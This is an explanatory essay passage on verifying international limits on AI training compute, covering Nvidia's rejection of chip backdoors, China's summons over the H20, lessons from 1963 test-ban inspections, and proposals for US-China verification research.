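In August 2025, Nvidia said in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden way into a device, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. Nvidia argues that criminals and hostile states would find and exploit such features, and that customers would stop trusting American technology.

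Nvidia's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government access through stored copies of the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia says the government's access alone undermined users' confidence.

This is a strong argument against a secret control, and against any switch that could shut down thousands of data centres if one key leaked. It applies to offline licensing and to the halting software in Plan A, even if their designs are public. It is much weaker against a meter or a location check, because neither needs a kill switch, although any extra firmware slightly increases what attackers can exploit.

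Nvidia does accept monitoring software that is optional and under the customer's control. Such software is fine for finding faults, but a dishonest owner would turn it off. In December 2026, Nvidia went beyond optional software and decided to require Fleet Intelligence at foreign companies that rent out chips. Those customers know about the software, so it isn't a hidden backdoor.

### Beijing questions Nvidia

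On 31 July 2025, a few days before Nvidia published its position, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over security risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in China. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator said some American lawmakers wanted "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit proof.

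Xinhua's report mentions no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). This left China like a verifier who receives a report without supporting evidence. Nvidia's word couldn't settle the question, and Nvidia had to show that its chips lacked a function, which is as hard as showing that a cluster ran no undeclared job.

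A summons isn't a penalty under Chinese law, but Geopolitechs notes that it could have led to a formal security review. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using its products. Less than two weeks after the summons, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had been discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work.

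These events support Nvidia's warning about lost customers, since the mere prospect of tracking gave Beijing a reason to object. But Beijing had other reasons too. American officials had publicly described the H20 as an inferior chip whose sale would hold back Huawei, and Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism rose sharply afterwards. China's Ministry of State Security had also been recommending domestic chips for sensitive work. Beijing might have steered buyers away from Nvidia even if nobody in Congress had proposed location checks.

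### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

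Daley concludes that each government based its number on a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept and how much spying the visits would allow, rather than on seismology. He expects negotiators to have the same argument about computing.

In compute accounting, for instance, a verifier who assumes that utilisation can reach at most 60% can use the example cluster's meter readings to rule out a total above 10^26 FLOP. A verifier who assumes a maximum of 90% can't rule it out from the same readings, and an opponent of the agreement would prefer that assumption.

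Daley also thinks that better monitoring could make agreement harder. His argument runs in a circle:

1. A state worries about what its rival could infer from the data, so it provides less.
2. With less data, the rival is less certain that the state is complying.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first state worry more.

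AI speeds up this cycle because software that can recognise a forbidden training run can also extract more secrets from the same records. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that new technology in general raises this problem, because information that helps one state monitor an agreement can also give it a military advantage.

#### Does better monitoring backfire?

The dispute of 1963 shows that doubt and fear of spying can block an agreement. It doesn't show that better instruments make things worse, and they might have helped. Suppose one of 100 suspicious tremors in a year was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 3% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7% chance. If better seismometers identified 80 of the tremors as earthquakes, leaving 20, three inspections would have a 15% chance. The Americans could then have accepted the Soviet number of three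 and still been more than twice as likely to catch the test as they would have been with seven inspections and the older seismometers.

Daley's later example of the Group of Scientific Experts also counts against an overly pessimistic reading. The group spent two decades testing methods that went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so shared technical work helped, although it was slow.

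Better analysis of raw records helps both inspectors and spies, but a faster zero-knowledge proof, or a meter that can release only agreed answers, gives inspectors more assurance without giving spies more data. Daley calls for something like this under the name "filterability", meaning that the parties should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the other side collected and kept. He says it is still conjecture whether this can work against a state.

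Daley's requirement for early warning makes filtering harder. If a verifier learns about a forbidden run only after someone has copied the finished model, it is too late to prevent much. He therefore wants continuous reports or reports during training. At 40% utilisation, the example cluster passes 10^25 FLOP on day 15, so a monthly report could arrive two weeks late. But even a daily yes-or-no answer would reveal the day the run crossed the threshold, and frequent readings would reveal its schedule.

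Daley assumes that both countries want warning of each other's progress. If one of them believes that a small lead in AI would become permanent, it has little reason to accept monitoring, however well the technology protects its secrets.

The arms-control record favours starting with modest verification. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, finds only a partial tendency for verification to become stricter as weapons become more dangerous. It suggests that adding compliance mechanisms to AI agreements could be more feasible than making inspections more intrusive. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, doubts that arms control is a suitable model at all, because it counts and limits weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology that depends on chips, energy and skilled people. Usage reports partly avoid this objection because they count computing. But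 Daley accepts that training compute is only a temporary warning sign, since better algorithms and more inference compute can produce new abilities without a larger training run.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The US and China have so far agreed to much less than usage reports. In September 2026 they agreed to continue talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed that the two governments notify each other of incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

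Even an AI incident channel between the US and China raises questions of confidentiality. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. He thought that whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

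Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously, but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports a warning from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. American sceptics distrust Beijing in turn. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicted before the September summit that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. McGuire recommended combining narrow talks with maximum pressure through export controls, the kind of pressure Beijing suspects is behind the talks.

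Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, examines how each country could gain confidence that the other was keeping its safety commitments. It proposes turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. For accelerator use, such a claim might be that no training run in a certain data centre exceeded 10^26 FLOP between two dates.

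The paper discusses three complementary approaches to checking claims, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It also considers how the two countries could develop the tools together in a way both trust. Joint development would address the problem behind the Nvidia summons, because Chinese engineers would have less reason to fear a hidden function in a device they had helped to design. Shih and colleagues present the paper, which commits neither government to anything, as preparation for dialogue, and say that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research and testing.

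### What the Institute for Progress would fund

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. The Institute for Progress wrote its report after this letter. It argues that governments should prepare verification in case they need it, though it doesn't recommend slowing down now. Without better tools, it says, an agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or closing data centres. Even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on verification technology.

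Six of its 23 recommendations concern verification:

- **A consortium.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would lead it jointly with industry. The consortium would set goals, give grants and coordinate most of the other work.
- **Test hardware.** Companies would donate equipment that researchers could tamper with and even break. One server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions.
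- **Prizes.** Philanthropists would fund small prizes for well-defined problems, such as recognising a workload from power readings or producing proofs faster, and a larger contest between teams.
- **A verifiable data centre.** A pilot would show whether the parts work together at a reasonable cost, and intelligence specialists would try to defeat it.
- **Government research.** The defence research agency DARPA would build complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation would fund the underlying science. The precedent is Project Vela, an American programme for checking Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban.
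- **Independent monitoring.** Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centres and try to learn how foreign rivals use their computing.

In the contest, each team would run real AI work on its own small cluster under a mock agreement, and could win prizes by breaking the agreement without getting caught or by proving that another team had broken it. Because most designs have not yet had such a test, the contest would fill an important gap in the evidence. However, each cluster would use less than a megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s, so a successful defence there wouldn't show that the same system works on 100,000 chips.

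The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is cautiously optimistic about verification, but would be surprised if industry's tools alone protected secrets as well as states demand in arms control. Companies mainly need to protect themselves from criminals and competitors, so public money seems necessary.

The Institute for Progress also wants the United States to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures jointly. That may be hard to reconcile with some of the other advice in the same report, which urges American intelligence agencies to target the executives and computer systems of Chinese AI laboratories, and urges Congress to tighten chip controls to extend the American lead. Each recommendation has its own logic, but a Chinese official who read them together could reasonably ask whether the monitoring devices were meant to verify the agreement or to spy.
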